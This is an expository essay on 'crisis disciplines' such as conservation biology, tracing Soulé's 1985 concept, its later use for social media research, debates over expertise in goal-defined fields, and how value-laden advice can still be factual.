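# Crisis disciplines: how fields with practical goals define expertise and act under uncertainty

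## What is a crisis discipline?

A crisis discipline is a field of research whose practitioners must often recommend action before they have settled its theory or gathered the evidence they want. Michael Soulé coined the term in *What Is Conservation Biology?* (1985) to describe conservation biology, then a young field devoted to preserving biological diversity. People in such a field share a goal, such as saving species or curing cancer, more than a theory. Other researchers have since applied the term to medicine, climate science and the study of online communication.

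Soulé's main example came from Irian Jaya, the Indonesian part of New Guinea. Logging and resettlement were advancing quickly there, and their effects were irreversible, so the Indonesian government set out to create a system of national parks. No biologist had ever visited two of the largest recommended sites. It only seemed likely that they held endemic species, which live nowhere else, and later reconnaissance confirmed that they did. The government fixed the park boundaries in 1981, and by the time Soulé wrote, development around them had ruled out all but minor adjustments.

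If the planners had waited for a survey, loggers and settlers would have decided much of the matter first. That is a good reason to act early, but the example gives it only limited support. Soulé got the story through a personal communication from the biologist Jared Diamond, and it describes one guess that turned out to be right, so it doesn't show how often such guesses fail. Planners who had picked the wrong forests would have faced the same deadline and found their boundaries just as hard to move.

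### Soulé's definition and his analogies

In a crisis discipline, Soulé wrote, "one must act before knowing all the facts". The work is therefore a mixture of science and art, and requires intuition as well as information. A conservation biologist may have to advise on the design or management of a reserve before feeling comfortable with the theory and data behind the advice, and has to tolerate the uncertainty. Soulé wrote that conservation biology is *often* a crisis discipline, but people tend to drop the "often" when they repeat the phrase.

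The urgency was political as well as biological. Government agencies and private organisations were asking conservation biologists about chemical pollution, introduced species, the sites and sizes of parks, and the smallest populations that could survive. Soulé observed that such decisions must often be made quickly "for political reasons". In his American examples, managers had to act on a particular animal or place with the knowledge they had: grizzly bears around Yellowstone, black-footed ferrets in Wyoming, condors in California, and the old Douglas-fir forests of the Pacific Northwest.

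He compared conservation biology's relation to ecology, its parent science, with surgery's relation to physiology and war's relation to political science. A physiologist can go on studying an organ they don't understand, but a surgeon with a bleeding patient has to operate with what physiologists know that day and rely on skill and judgement for the rest. The war analogy adds an opponent and a struggle over who gets what, which fits conservation rather well because somebody usually wants the land for another purpose. Both analogies also suggest a short, intense episode with an end, which has proved less accurate.

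Soulé's third comparison is with cancer biology. His Figure 1 presents conservation biology and cancer biology as synthetic sciences, which take their questions and techniques from many other disciplines, some of them outside biology. A dashed line indicates that the borders between disciplines, and between "basic" and "applied" research, are artificial. The figure also includes the social sciences. Soulé argued that anyone recommending where to put a park should consider the indigenous people who live there, the local economy and the logging profits the country would give up.

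Soulé's choice of cancer for the comparison probably has little significance. In an interview recorded in 2019 and published in *Revisiting Soule 1985* (Sridhar 2021), he could not remember exactly why he chose it, but thought it was because both names start with the letter C and readers would find that easy to remember. He was much clearer about the purpose of the article. In the 1980s a scientist was either pure or applied, and colleagues regarded applied work as second-rate. He wanted to make that boundary matter less. The comparison was partly a bid for respectability, but the likeness is real, since cancer researchers also borrow from wherever they can to change an outcome.

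Soulé also contrasts conservation biology with older, neighbouring fields. Fisheries biology, forestry and wildlife management overlap heavily with it, but most of their money has to go to commercial and recreational benefits for people, and most of their attention to a few valuable species such as trees, deer and waterfowl. Conservation biologists give more weight to whole systems and to the very long run, including the capacity of species to go on evolving. They therefore make hurried decisions in pursuit of goals that span many generations, and the results that would show whether a decision was right may come long after the people who made it have retired.

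### A practical goal, a deadline and unsettled theory

"Crisis discipline" covers three features at once, and a field can have any of them without the others.

Every science depends on epistemic values, such as accuracy, which concern truth. A practical goal adds what philosophers call non-epistemic values, which are moral, social or practical, such as the conviction that the loss of a species is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservation Biology* (2016) notes that many writers have compared conservation biology to medicine in this respect, with biodiversity taking the place of the patient's well-being. Soulé thought that ethical norms were part of any mission- or crisis-oriented discipline, and he listed his field's norms separately from its working assumptions about how nature behaves.

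According to Discover's *The future of conservation*, the biologist E. O. Wilson called conservation biology "a discipline with a deadline" in 2000, and Mark Burgman repeated the phrase when he became editor of the field's flagship journal, judging that not much had changed. A deadline is a date after which an option disappears, whatever researchers know by then. Researchers seldom set that date, and in Irian Jaya it depended on how fast loggers worked.

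Unsettled theory is a different problem from missing evidence. Medicine's standard way of getting evidence is the randomised controlled trial, which assigns treatments by chance so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the treatment. A trial can show that a drug works even when nobody knows how. Conservation planners in New Guinea had neither settled theory nor trial evidence. Ecologists were still arguing about how communities of species hold together, and nobody had time to randomise forests and wait to see which ones kept their animals.

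Real fields combine these features differently. Forestry has a practical goal, but a forester planning the next harvest does not usually face an emergency. Cosmology has large open questions of theory, but no one is harmed if answering them takes another fifty years. Epidemic control has a practical goal and a pressing deadline, but some of the knowledge it needs is old. Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom (2021), in *Reply to Cheong and Jones*, point out that the scientists who called for basic public health measures against COVID-19 could draw on centuries of knowledge and still failed to move political leaders and public opinion. Much about the new virus was unknown at the start, but the difficulty with those basic measures was persuading people to adopt them, and more research on whether they worked would not have solved it.

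Cancer biology is harder to classify. Its goal is practical and its theory is incomplete, but a laboratory researcher studying how tumours spread has no deadline for an answer, while an oncologist treating a patient does. The same person may do both jobs in one week. Deadlines apply to decisions more than to whole fields, which is probably why Soulé wrote "often". A conservation biologist can spend ten years studying the genetics of small populations and then have a month to comment on a boundary. The description "crisis discipline" fits the second task best, because it combines a practical goal, incomplete theory and a deadline.

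We can call any field with a practical goal, urgent or not, a "mission-driven discipline". Every crisis discipline is mission-driven. Forestry is also mission-driven, but it resembles a crisis discipline only occasionally, when a pest or a fire season gets out of hand. Soulé and Bruce Wilcox described conservation biology as mission-oriented in 1980, and Soulé added the word "crisis" five years later. *A Mission-Driven Discipline* (Meine, Soulé and Noss, 2006), a history of the field, presents conservation biology as putting science "at the service of society".

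### Other meanings of "crisis", and post-normal science

The medical history of the word "crisis" suits Soulé's purpose. The ecologist Marco Malavasi (2025), in *Beyond crisis and grief*, traces it to a Greek verb for separating wheat from chaff, and then to the Hippocratic physicians of the fifth century BCE, who used it for the point in an illness at which the patient would either live or die. Malavasi argues that biodiversity loss no longer fits this meaning, because it has gone on for decades with no single turning point. He thinks that people who treat it as a series of emergencies manage the symptoms and neglect the economic and political causes.

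He has a point about the decline as a whole, but particular decisions can still be urgent. The chance to set the boundary of a park in Irian Jaya closed at a certain moment, and a better understanding of the global economy ten years later would not have reopened it. Surgery is a fair analogy for that decision, but it does not describe the forty years around it well.

Philosophers of science are more likely to associate "crisis" with Thomas Kuhn, who used the word differently. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles within a framework they all accept. Some results don't fit the framework. If enough of them accumulate, or if they contradict something central to it, researchers lose confidence in the framework. Kuhn called this loss of confidence a crisis. One of his examples is astronomy before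 Copernicus. Astronomers kept adjusting an Earth-centred system that never quite matched their observations, until some of them were ready to consider a different one.

Kuhn's crisis is a problem within a science, while Soulé's is a problem in the world that the science studies, so Soulé was not announcing a scientific revolution. Astronomers could work with a failing system for generations without anyone dying as a result. Conservation biology in 1985, by contrast, was so young that, as Soulé admitted, nobody had yet systematised its assumptions, so it hardly had a shared framework to lose faith in. A field could be in both kinds of crisis at once if its central theory collapsed while people were relying on it for urgent advice.

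Post-normal science, which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed in the early 1990s, is closer to Soulé's idea. The name alludes to Kuhn's normal science. It concerns problems, many of them environmental, in which facts are uncertain, values are in dispute, stakes are high and decisions are urgent. Funtowicz and Ravetz sorted problems by the uncertainty about the system and the stakes of the decision. Where both are low, ordinary applied science is enough. Where either is moderate, the decision also needs professional judgement, like that of a surgeon or senior engineer. Where either is very high, they argued, experts alone can no longer vouch for the quality of the answer. They proposed an "extended peer community", in which people affected by a decision help to examine the evidence and the assumptions behind it, and contribute their own knowledge.

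Both accounts involve uncertain facts and urgent decisions. Malavasi links conservation to post-normal science because conservation decisions must take account of diverse peoples and cultures as well as biodiversity, a difficulty that he thinks matches the theory's emphasis on uncertainty, conflicting values and high stakes. But Soulé treated values differently from Funtowicz and Ravetz. He started from the goodness of biological diversity, which he believed most conservationists and many biologists already accepted. Funtowicz and Ravetz started from disagreement about goals, and drew a conclusion about who should take part in judging the science. Their example of professional judgement is the surgeon, whom Soulé used as the model for a whole discipline. Surgeon and patient normally want the same thing, but the people with an interest in a forest in New Guinea may not, and by Soulé's own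 account a planner has to consider local communities and the income from timber. By that standard, the Irian Jaya parks were closer to a post-normal problem than to surgery.

The two ideas also classify different things. Post-normal science is a category of problem, which a chemist or an economist may work on briefly before returning to routine work. A crisis discipline is a field with journals, degrees and careers. These give it a continuity that a passing problem lacks, but they also create a risk that Soulé noticed late in life, when he told Sridhar that conservation biology was turning from a passion into a career path.

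### Who has claimed the label since

Fields of the sort Soulé described existed before he named them. In 2017, the historian Michael Egan applied the term to the environmental sciences of the 1970s, which grew out of explicit fears of ecological collapse, and grouped them as "survival science". The label has lasted within conservation, with amendments. Kareiva and Marvier (2012), who wanted to widen the field into a "conservation science" that also serves human well-being, kept the label under the heading "Still a crisis discipline but evidence based". Existential risk studies, the field concerned with human extinction and comparably permanent losses, is another candidate for the label.

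Seventeen researchers in biology, psychology, philosophy and other fields argued in *Stewardship of global collective behavior* (Bak-Coleman, Alfano and colleagues, 2021) that the study of collective behaviour "must rise to a 'crisis discipline'" as medicine, conservation and climate science had done. They used "collective behaviour" to mean what groups do as a result of how individuals produce and share information. Older research in the field concerned schools of fish and swarms of locusts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues worried that social media had changed how information moves among billions of people, with consequences that nobody understood.

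They argued for urgency by analogy with ecosystems. Complex systems can absorb disturbance up to a point and then change suddenly, often irreversibly. Companies had rebuilt human communication to hold attention and sell advertising, with no theory of what would follow. The University of Washington's *Communication technology study of collective behavior must be crisis discipline researchers argue* (2021) draws a parallel with conservation and climate science, where poorly regulated industries also pursue profit while destabilising systems everyone relies on. Joseph Bak-Coleman, the lead author, said that if the world had about a decade to act on climate change, it had far less time to sort out its social systems. The evidence for this deadline is weaker than in Irian Jaya, where anybody could watch the loggers advance. It was plausible that social media had done harm, but the claim that the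 harm would soon become irreversible was a conjecture.

Carl Bergstrom, a biologist who co-wrote the paper, gave the journalist Eli Sanders the fullest account of what they expected the label to change, in *Crisis Discipline*. He said researchers should bring in people from many disciplines, establish what they already know, act on it, and monitor whether the action helps. They should build the theory as they go, since they could not spend thirty years working out how information flows through social networks before acting. This required data that the platforms kept to themselves, a situation Bergstrom compared to fighting climate change while ExxonMobil owned all the thermometers. He favoured careful regulation, more transparency and more control for users over what they see. He was lukewarm about the paper's suggestion that technology workers take a kind of Hippocratic oath, because he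 thought a doctor's duty to one patient may not carry over to a system in which responsibility is so widely spread.

Two readers, Cheong and Jones, wrote to the journal to argue that the label called for more action, and that people should start reducing the scale of online networks at once. In their reply, Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom restated Soulé's principle that in a crisis discipline one must act without delay on a system one does not fully understand, but they rejected the proposal. They answered that sudden shocks to complex systems are a classic cause of cascading failure, and that nobody had shown that a hasty restructuring would be safe or even feasible. They thought scientists should raise the alarm and supply the knowledge for informed decisions, but not engage in "large-scale social engineering".

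The case for urgency and the case against the remedy are in some tension because both assume that complex systems are fragile. The position is still defensible if "acting" includes demanding data and advising regulators. It is much more cautious than turning an unexplored forest into a park, because protecting a forest mostly means leaving it as it is, whereas rebuilding a communication network is itself a large disturbance.

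Some people took up the proposal. In November 2021, the Institute for Rebooting Social Media, at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, held an invited workshop on what it would mean to treat social media as a crisis discipline. *Social media as a crisis discipline* (Hong and Chandra, 2021) described the workshop the following month.

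## Who belongs to a field defined by its goal?

A physicist is roughly someone who has learned physics, but a conservation biologist is harder to define, because Soulé and his colleagues built their field around saving species and borrowed most of its theory. Membership could depend on training in a common body of theory and method, contribution to saving species, commitment to that goal, or recognition by a licensing body or established members. People in mission-driven fields use all four tests, usually without saying which, and the tests often give different answers for the same person.

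The disagreement matters in practice when somebody needs advice. A government planning a park has to decide whom to consult before it fixes the boundary, and a patient with a tumour has to decide whose recommendation to follow.

### How conservation biology found its members

Soulé began using the name "conservation biology" for his own work around 1976, according to the historian Curt Meine's chapter in Sodhi and Ehrlich's *Conservation Biology for All* (2010). Two years earlier, on sabbatical in Australia, he had visited Otto Frankel, who suggested they produce a book together on genetics and conservation. Work on that book led to the First International Conference on Conservation Biology in September 1978. To outsiders, the participants looked like "an odd assortment of academics, zoo-keepers, and wildlife conservationists". They had little training in common, and many had come because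 their own professional priorities had changed.

The profession formally began at the second conference, in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Two committees, led by Jared Diamond and Peter Brussard, had discussed whether the field needed a society and a journal. According to Soulé's account, reproduced in the Society for Conservation Biology's *History of the Society*, those present then approved an informal motion by acclamation on 8 May 1985 and asked him to take the next steps. The journal *Conservation Biology* first appeared in May 1987, with 25 papers from the Ann Arbor conference. Its editor, David Ehrenfeld, had a background in medicine and physiological ecology. More than 200 people came to the society's first annual meeting, in Montana in June 1987.

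In *The Soul(é) of Conservation*, the ecologist Stuart Pimm concludes that what matters in conservation is a person's choice of problems and their knowledge that their studies so far won't be enough to solve them, whatever the subject of their PhD. He recalls that Michael Soulé, then a stranger, phoned to invite him to a meeting about conservation in Ann Arbor. When Pimm asked what conservation was, Soulé replied, "Well, whatever it is, you are doing it!" Pimm has told people ever since that conservation is what he does. As an example of its problems, he gives Soulé's survey of the canyons around San Diego, in which Soulé asked which species disappear from an isolated canyon, why, and with what consequences. Pimm thought the answers needed a much broader range of ideas than any single discipline could supply.

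This is the contribution test in a pure form, since Pimm didn't know that the field existed when Soulé applied it to him. But on the same call, Soulé mentioned that he had done his doctorate with the biologist Paul Ehrlich and that he and Pimm had colleagues in common. Pimm describes this as arm-twisting, which it probably was, but it also suggests that training and recognition had narrowed the list of people Soulé would think of calling.

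The contribution test has advantages for a young field. The advances that Soulé credited to conservation biology in 1985 included a technique from the San Diego Zoo for telling male from female in birds whose sexes look alike. Keepers who cannot tell the sexes apart have trouble breeding the birds, so this was useful work, and someone could do it without knowing any ecology.

Taken literally, the test of contributing to the goal is far too broad. A lawyer who blocks a dam may save more species than most biologists, and a logging company that goes bankrupt can save a forest unintentionally. The test can also be too narrow. Someone who spends twenty years on a theory of reserve design that turns out to be wrong may have contributed nothing to the goal, but nobody would say they had been working in another field. Contributions also often become visible only after an agency has made the decision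 it wanted advice on.

### The border with forestry and wildlife management

Soulé distinguished conservation biology from forestry, fisheries biology and wildlife management mainly by those fields' commercial and recreational aims. He did not claim that people in them were worse scientists or knew less about animals. He also conceded that the distinction was already becoming less clear, because some resource agencies were becoming more "ecological" and conservation biologists often worked on one endangered species at a time.

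Some people in neighbouring fields thought conservation biologists had given existing work a new name and dismissed the experience of foresters and wildlife managers. Other critics called the field amorphous, too reliant on models and too short of data to be of practical use. Ehrenfeld replied in 1992 that "Conservation biology is not defined by a discipline but by its goal". This is a fair answer to the charge of amorphousness, since a field with a goal can do without a tidy list of methods. But it does little to show that the field was new, because if the goal defines the field, anyone who already pursued that goal was already a member.

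Gawlik (1992), in *Conservation Biology and the Evolution of a Land Ethic*, makes this case from within wildlife science. In 1937, Paul Errington and Frederick Hamerstrom had described their own profession, wildlife management, as "the new and growing field of conservation biology". Hamerstrom had joined a programme in Wisconsin that aimed to keep enough prairie chickens for people to hunt. As the birds' habitat shrank, he came to think the plan might not provide any birds for hunters but could save the species in the state. He and his colleagues gave equal weight to hunting the birds, watching them and knowing that they existed, and they proposed a network of small grassland reserves scattered among farms.

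His wife and collaborator, Frances Hamerstrom, began studying harriers in 1957 because she wanted to know whether they mate for life, which they don't. Over many years she recorded the hawks' nests, prey, movements and breeding success, as well as local farming practices. When harriers began to behave oddly and raise few young, she could see that something had changed even though there were still plenty of birds. She and her colleagues traced the trouble to the pesticide DDT.

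Judged by any reasonable test of their contributions, both Hamerstroms were conservation biologists, although Frederick started out in the kind of programme that Soulé contrasted with conservation biology. But they were exceptional, so they can't stand for wildlife managers in general. Gawlik himself reports that wildlife managers kept concentrating on economically important species after the public had begun to want protection for many others, and he thinks the new society filled that gap. Soulé's distinction seems to have accurately described where institutions spent their money, but to have been a poor guide to whether a particular forester or game manager belonged to the field.

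### Caring about the outcome

Some conservation biologists also expect their colleagues to care whether species survive. Pimm writes that you wouldn't want a physician who did not mind whether you lived or died, and asks why anyone should support a conservation organisation that is indifferent to species. A former president of the Society for Conservation Biology, writing for the Endangered Species Coalition, says that large majorities of the society's members have consistently supported advocacy, and that the society is *for* conservation biology and not merely about it.

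The comparison with physicians is less helpful than it seems, because most patients would choose a skilful surgeon over a caring one if they couldn't have both. A field that required commitment would exclude a statistician who doesn't care about birds but can find the error in a population estimate. It would also struggle to exclude anyone else, since hunters, loggers and developers often express the same love of nature as professional conservationists, as Soulé observed in a footnote. He added that honourable people may be unable to live by their values or may disagree about what those values require.

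A commitment test can also make researchers reluctant to report some findings. Peery, Jones and colleagues observe in *The conundrum of agenda-driven science in conservation* that the field's mission can be in tension with objective science. If researchers must show devotion to a species to belong to the field, reporting that the species is doing well without help takes some courage.

A test of commitment for membership can also become a test of seniority. Pimm describes a 2013 meeting at which he and Soulé bluntly told the head of a large conservation organisation to stop promoting a "new conservation" that they thought too relaxed about extinction and protected areas. Conservationists disagree about values, and Pimm gives only one side of the quarrel, but his closing complaint is that, as Soulé had pointed out, these people "weren't there at the beginning". In 2006 the Society for Conservation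 Biology had more than 12,000 members in over 140 countries, and few of them can have been in Ann Arbor at the beginning.

### Licences and tumour boards in cancer care

Doctors who treat cancer rely much more on formal recognition. In the United States, the American Board of Internal Medicine recognised medical oncology, which treats cancer mainly with drugs, as a subspecialty in 1972 and held the first examination in 1973. Doctors must complete years of supervised training before they can sit the examination. A patient can therefore ask for a certificate that a stranger has reached a minimum standard, which a government planning a park cannot do.

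A certificate is a much poorer guide to who is helping to cure the disease. Chemists, geneticists and statisticians can work on cancer without an oncology certificate, and a doctor may keep the title after they have stopped reading the journals. It is therefore easier to enter the field to do research than to treat patients. That seems sensible, because a bad prescription can kill a patient, while a bad idea in a laboratory mostly wastes money.

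A surgeon, a medical oncologist and a radiotherapist may each be competent and each prefer the treatment they provide, so certification doesn't settle which of them should decide. Many hospitals therefore hold tumour boards, or multidisciplinary team meetings, where these specialists discuss individual cases with the pathologists and radiologists who interpret the tissue samples and scans. The board recommends a plan, but the patient and the treating doctor make the decision.

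Such meetings change some patients' diagnoses. *The impact of multidisciplinary team meetings on patient assessment, management and outcomes in oncology settings* (Pillay and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 27 studies and found that between 4 and 45 per cent of the patients discussed had changes to their diagnostic reports. The range is wide because the studies covered different cancers and hospitals. A changed report is not necessarily a better one, and the review found little good evidence about the meetings' effect on survival.

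The two best-known studies of outcomes had different results. Kesson and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of multidisciplinary team working on breast cancer survival*, followed nearly 14,000 women in the west of Scotland. Before hospitals in Glasgow introduced team working in 1995, deaths from breast cancer there were 11 per cent higher than in neighbouring areas. Afterwards they were 18 per cent lower. Hospitals were not randomly assigned to the change, so other improvements in Glasgow may explain part of the difference. Keating and colleagues (2013), in *Tumor Boards and the Quality of Cancer Care*, compared 138 hospitals for American veterans on 27 measures of care and survival. After allowing for the number of comparisons, they found a clear association with tumour boards on only one measure. But they recorded whether a hospital had a board, and could say little about how well it worked.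 Boards probably help when the specialists prepare and the treating doctor listens, but a hospital can have a board without either happening.

### Experience in place of certificates

Soulé wanted to admit useful people whatever their background, and oncologists wanted some assurance of competence. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) tried to do both. They began with a problem also seen in Irian Jaya, that politicians need decisions before scientists reach a consensus. Other sociologists had shown that certified scientists are not the only people with relevant knowledge. Collins and Evans agreed, but thought their colleagues had given no grounds for limiting who should be consulted.

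Collins and Evans proposed judging expertise by experience. At the centre of a scientific dispute there may be only a dozen people who have done the relevant experiments or worked on the relevant theory. They have spent longer on the problem than other scientists, alongside others working on it, but they hold no extra certificate. If experience qualifies them, Collins and Evans argued, it should also qualify people with no certificate at all, provided that their experience is specialised and relevant to the question. By the same reasoning, Collins and Evans treat scientists who comment outside their specialism as ordinary citizens, with no special authority.

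Collins and Evans distinguished two main levels of skill. Someone with contributory expertise can do a field's work and add to it. Someone with interactional expertise can have an interesting discussion of the work with its practitioners but can't do it. The distinction came from their own field, where a sociologist who studies physicists must learn to talk about physics but rarely does any. They also described managers of large projects, who may never have worked in the sciences they coordinate but know from a related one what it takes to make a contribution. They expected such people to manage better than outsiders, although they offered little evidence beyond interviews. The description fits Soulé reasonably well, since he was a population geneticist who had to get good work out of zookeepers and philosophers.

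Their main test case came from the sociologist Brian Wynne. In 1986, fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident contaminated the fells of Cumbria, in north-west England, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. The farmers knew how their sheep grazed and how rainwater moved across the hills. They had also farmed for decades beside the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant, so they had long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grass. Government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. By Wynne's account, the farmers warned that sheep used to the open fell would lose condition in fenced plots, but the scientists set up an experiment with fenced sheep anyway and later abandoned it for much the same reason.

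Collins and Evans concluded that the farmers had contributory expertise, in some respects better than the scientists' own, and objected to calling it "lay". To separate this expertise from the farmers' interests, they imagined that London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have had an owner's right to a say, but the expertise about the sheep would have stayed with the farmers.

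Neither training nor a certificate would have brought the farmers into the discussion. A commitment test would not have helped much, because they wanted to sell their sheep and were not especially committed to radiation ecology. They could contribute, but they had trouble making scientists listen. On this analysis, they lacked interactional expertise. Only one side needs it, and Collins and Evans thought the scientists could have supplied it by learning how farmers talk about sheep. Otherwise, a go-between such as a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself might have put the farmers' case in terms the scientists would accept.

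American AIDS activists dealt with researchers directly. Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, describes how they gained credibility with researchers and government officials, and so changed the way biomedical researchers worked. They read trial protocols, went to conferences and learned the vocabulary of virology and statistics. One of them, Martin Delaney of San Francisco, had earlier joined a trial of a hepatitis drug that cured him but damaged the nerves in his feet. He thought this was a fair deal, and he wanted patients, not doctors, to judge which risks were worth running (*The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*, Times Higher Education, 1997).

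Delaney's demand concerned patients' rights, and making it required no knowledge of virology. The activists also had technical knowledge to offer about how desperate people behave in a trial. Some participants shared their pills with others or had them analysed to find out whether they were taking a placebo, and some secretly took other drugs. Strict rules therefore produced less tidy data than the researchers supposed. Activists pressed for trials that admitted a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines. By the early 1990s they had won such changes, as well as seats on the committees that planned government-funded trials.

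The two cases support Collins and Evans on the value of uncertified experience, but the activists' success had a downside. Collins and Evans mention the worry that researchers accepted the activists only once they had taken on the manner, and perhaps the opinions, of scientists. People who master a technical language to represent a community may also drift away from members who haven't learned it. The farmers, who kept their own way of talking, had little influence.

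Collins and Evans admit to a larger gap in their account. Somebody has to decide which fields are relevant before anyone can ask who is expert in them, and on this they have almost nothing to offer beyond appeals to what Western scientific society accepts. This is most of the difficulty for a field defined by its goal, because the goal of saving a forest does not settle whether one needs a geneticist, an economist or someone who has lived there for fifty years. Jasanoff (2003) made a similar objection in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, arguing that the public's role is to challenge how officials and experts have framed the question, as well as to supply overlooked experts. A villager in Irian Jaya might have had nothing to add on the distribution of endemic species and still have had good reason to ask why the planners were discussing only that.

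### Enthusiasts and trespassers

One objection to defining a field by its goal is that the field then has no way to keep out enthusiasts who lack competence. Anyone can care about species or cancer and claim to be contributing. Interactional expertise makes this worse, because outsiders find it hard to tell a person who has learned to talk like a specialist from an actual specialist.

Collins and Evans give an example of what can go wrong when people without the right skills judge a result. In July 1984, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train at high speed into a flask of the kind it used to transport spent nuclear fuel, while the public watched on television. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told viewers that if this didn't convince them, nothing would. Other experts pointed out that engineers had removed the wheels from the flask's wagon and that there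 were no rails beyond the point of impact, so the test lacked two things that might have made the crash worse. Being concerned about nuclear safety would not have helped a viewer notice this.

The usual reply is that nobody has to be competent at "conservation" or "curing cancer" as a whole. Other geneticists can judge a geneticist's estimate of inbreeding, and other pathologists can judge a pathologist's reading of a slide. An enthusiast without a skill that some group of practitioners would recognise can join the society but can't contribute to the technical part of a decision. On this view, skills can come from unexpected places. Scientists have brought in stage magicians to examine claims about the paranormal, as well as the immunologist Jacques Benveniste's claim that water retains a memory of substances once dissolved in it. Magicians know a great deal about deception, a subject an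 immunologist may know very little about. Collins and Evans thought it reasonable to consult magicians as long as the scientists did not hand the whole question over to them.

I find no flaw in this reply as far as individual skills go, but it leaves out the job of combining them.

Somebody still has to weigh the geneticist's estimate against the economist's, and usually nobody has contributory expertise in doing that. When outcomes are slow to appear, it is also hard to tell who does it well.

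The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne named the danger in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019). A trespasser is competent in one field but passes judgement in another where they are not. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes and then promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for illnesses including cancer. Later trials did not find the benefit he claimed. Pauling's success in chemistry gave him confidence and an audience, but neither showed that he could judge a cancer treatment.

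Ballantyne points out that many questions are hybrids, which people can answer only by combining evidence and techniques from several fields. Mission-driven fields deal largely with such questions. A biologist working alone who recommends a park boundary will almost certainly trespass on other fields, because the timber and the local people matter too. Ballantyne recommends more modesty about judgements outside one's own field, and sees collaboration across fields as one way to make them responsibly.

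Collaboration works best where someone has already brought the collaborators together. A tumour board, for example, meets every week or so with a pathologist present. A biologist with a month to comment on a park boundary may have no economist to call, but the timber is still relevant even if the biologist doesn't mention it. The biologist will probably have to give some advice outside their own field. They can at least tell the agency which parts of the advice come from their field and which are an outsider's guess, so that it knows where to seek a second opinion if there is time.

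## Can a field aim at a value and still explain the world?

Recommending a park boundary requires a view about what is worth keeping, which no survey of the forest can supply. Soulé thought conservation biology could hold such values and still explain nature, as long as biologists kept statements about values separate from statements about nature. A sceptic might instead conclude that the field is a cause with some science attached. Soulé's 1985 article lists the two kinds of statement separately as "postulates", or starting assumptions.

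### Soulé's two lists

The functional postulates are four working assumptions about how nature behaves, which Soulé drew from evidence, theory and intuition. The first is that many of the species in a natural community have evolved in response to one another. The second is that many ecological processes fail or become erratic when the area is too small or too large. The third is that chance has more influence than natural selection in very small populations, and biologists derived rules about minimum population sizes from this idea. The fourth is that nature reserves cannot sustain large, rare species without help, because the reserves are too small and isolated for new arrivals to replace the species that die out.

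Any of these could turn out to be wrong. Soulé named an alternative to the first, the hypothesis that communities are random collections of species. He thought this alternative had little support in general, but conceded that ecologists often could not show that competition had shaped groups of similar species.

The normative postulates are statements of value. Soulé held that the diversity of organisms, the complexity of ecosystems and evolution are good. He added that biotic diversity has "intrinsic value, irrespective of its instrumental or utilitarian value", which means that a species would be worth keeping even if no one ever had a use for it. He considered this last postulate the most fundamental of the four.

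Soulé did not think anyone could test or prove such statements. Evidence about the consequences of losing species persuades only people who already object to those consequences. Even if ecologists showed that losing species turns grassland into desert or fills lakes with rotting organic material, he argued, it would not follow logically that the loss was bad, since similar events in the past produced fossil fuels.

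Soulé nevertheless counted the values as part of the field, because they provide standards for judging what people do to nature. They also influence what biologists study. He pointed out that his third and fourth functional postulates rest on the unstated assumption that it is good for evolution to continue. The claim that chance dominates in small populations is ordinary genetics, and someone who doesn't care about wildlife could check it. It appears on a short list of the field's fundamentals because conservation biologists want populations to keep evolving, but their wanting this doesn't affect whether the genetics is right.

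The values are also more particular than they sound. Soulé objected to untimely extinction caused by people, and he regarded natural extinction as neutral or even good. He excluded the suffering of individual animals, so a biologist who leaves an abandoned fledgling to die has done nothing wrong by the field's standards. He also valued a large, genetically varied population above a small, uniform one of the same species. Taken literally, his first value has an implication few people would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if destroying biodiversity is always bad, it would be wrong to exterminate the Ebola virus.

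Soulé believed that most conservationists shared these values, but biologists whom David Takacs interviewed in the 1990s disagreed about intrinsic value. David Ehrenfeld, the first editor of *Conservation Biology*, said he just believed in it and couldn't prove it. The ecologist Daniel Janzen thought the phrase contradicted itself, because value is a human notion. The encyclopedia raises the question of how a claim that prominent members dispute could be an axiom of their field. It probably can't be, but biologists can still work out together how to save a bird even if they disagree about why it matters.

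### Advice that can be true or false

The philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto's *The Aim and Structure of Applied Research* (1993) offers a way to separate the facts in a piece of advice from the value behind it. In his account, basic research typically produces statements of the form "X causes A in situation B", while much applied research produces what the philosopher G. H. von Wright called technical norms, which have the form "If you want A, and you believe you are in situation B, then you ought to do X." Von Wright's example was that if you want to make a hut habitable, you ought to heat it.

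The instruction "Heat the hut" is neither true nor false. The conditional statement "If you want to make the hut habitable, you ought to heat it" is true if heating is necessary for that goal, and even someone who doesn't want a habitable hut can agree that heating is necessary. Niiniluoto also allowed weaker versions. If action X is enough to bring about goal A but other methods would also work, doing X is rational but not obligatory. If X only makes A more likely, he called it "profitable".

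Researchers can support a technical norm "from above", by deriving it from a general theory, or "from below", by testing the action. Neither kind of support requires them to want the result. In Niiniluoto's example, a militarist and a pacifist can both accept that a piece of military advice is true in this conditional form and still disagree sharply about its relevance.

The northern spotted owl of the Pacific Northwest is an example from conservation. Logging of old forest first threatened it, and the barred owl, a competitor that has spread into its range, is now the greater threat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the US Fish and Wildlife Service has adopted a strategy that permits killing 470,900 barred owls over thirty years. The technical norm behind it is roughly that if you want spotted owls to survive in these forests, and barred owls are displacing them, you ought to remove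 barred owls.

Keeping spotted owls is a chosen goal, but whether barred owls are displacing them, and whether removing barred owls would help, are empirical questions. Wiens and colleagues (2021) investigated them by removing barred owls from parts of five study areas and leaving them in other parts. Spotted owl numbers fell by about 0.2 per cent a year where the researchers removed barred owls and by about 12 per cent a year where they didn't. If the numbers had fallen equally fast in both, the case for removal would have been seriously weakened, however much the researchers wanted to keep spotted owls.

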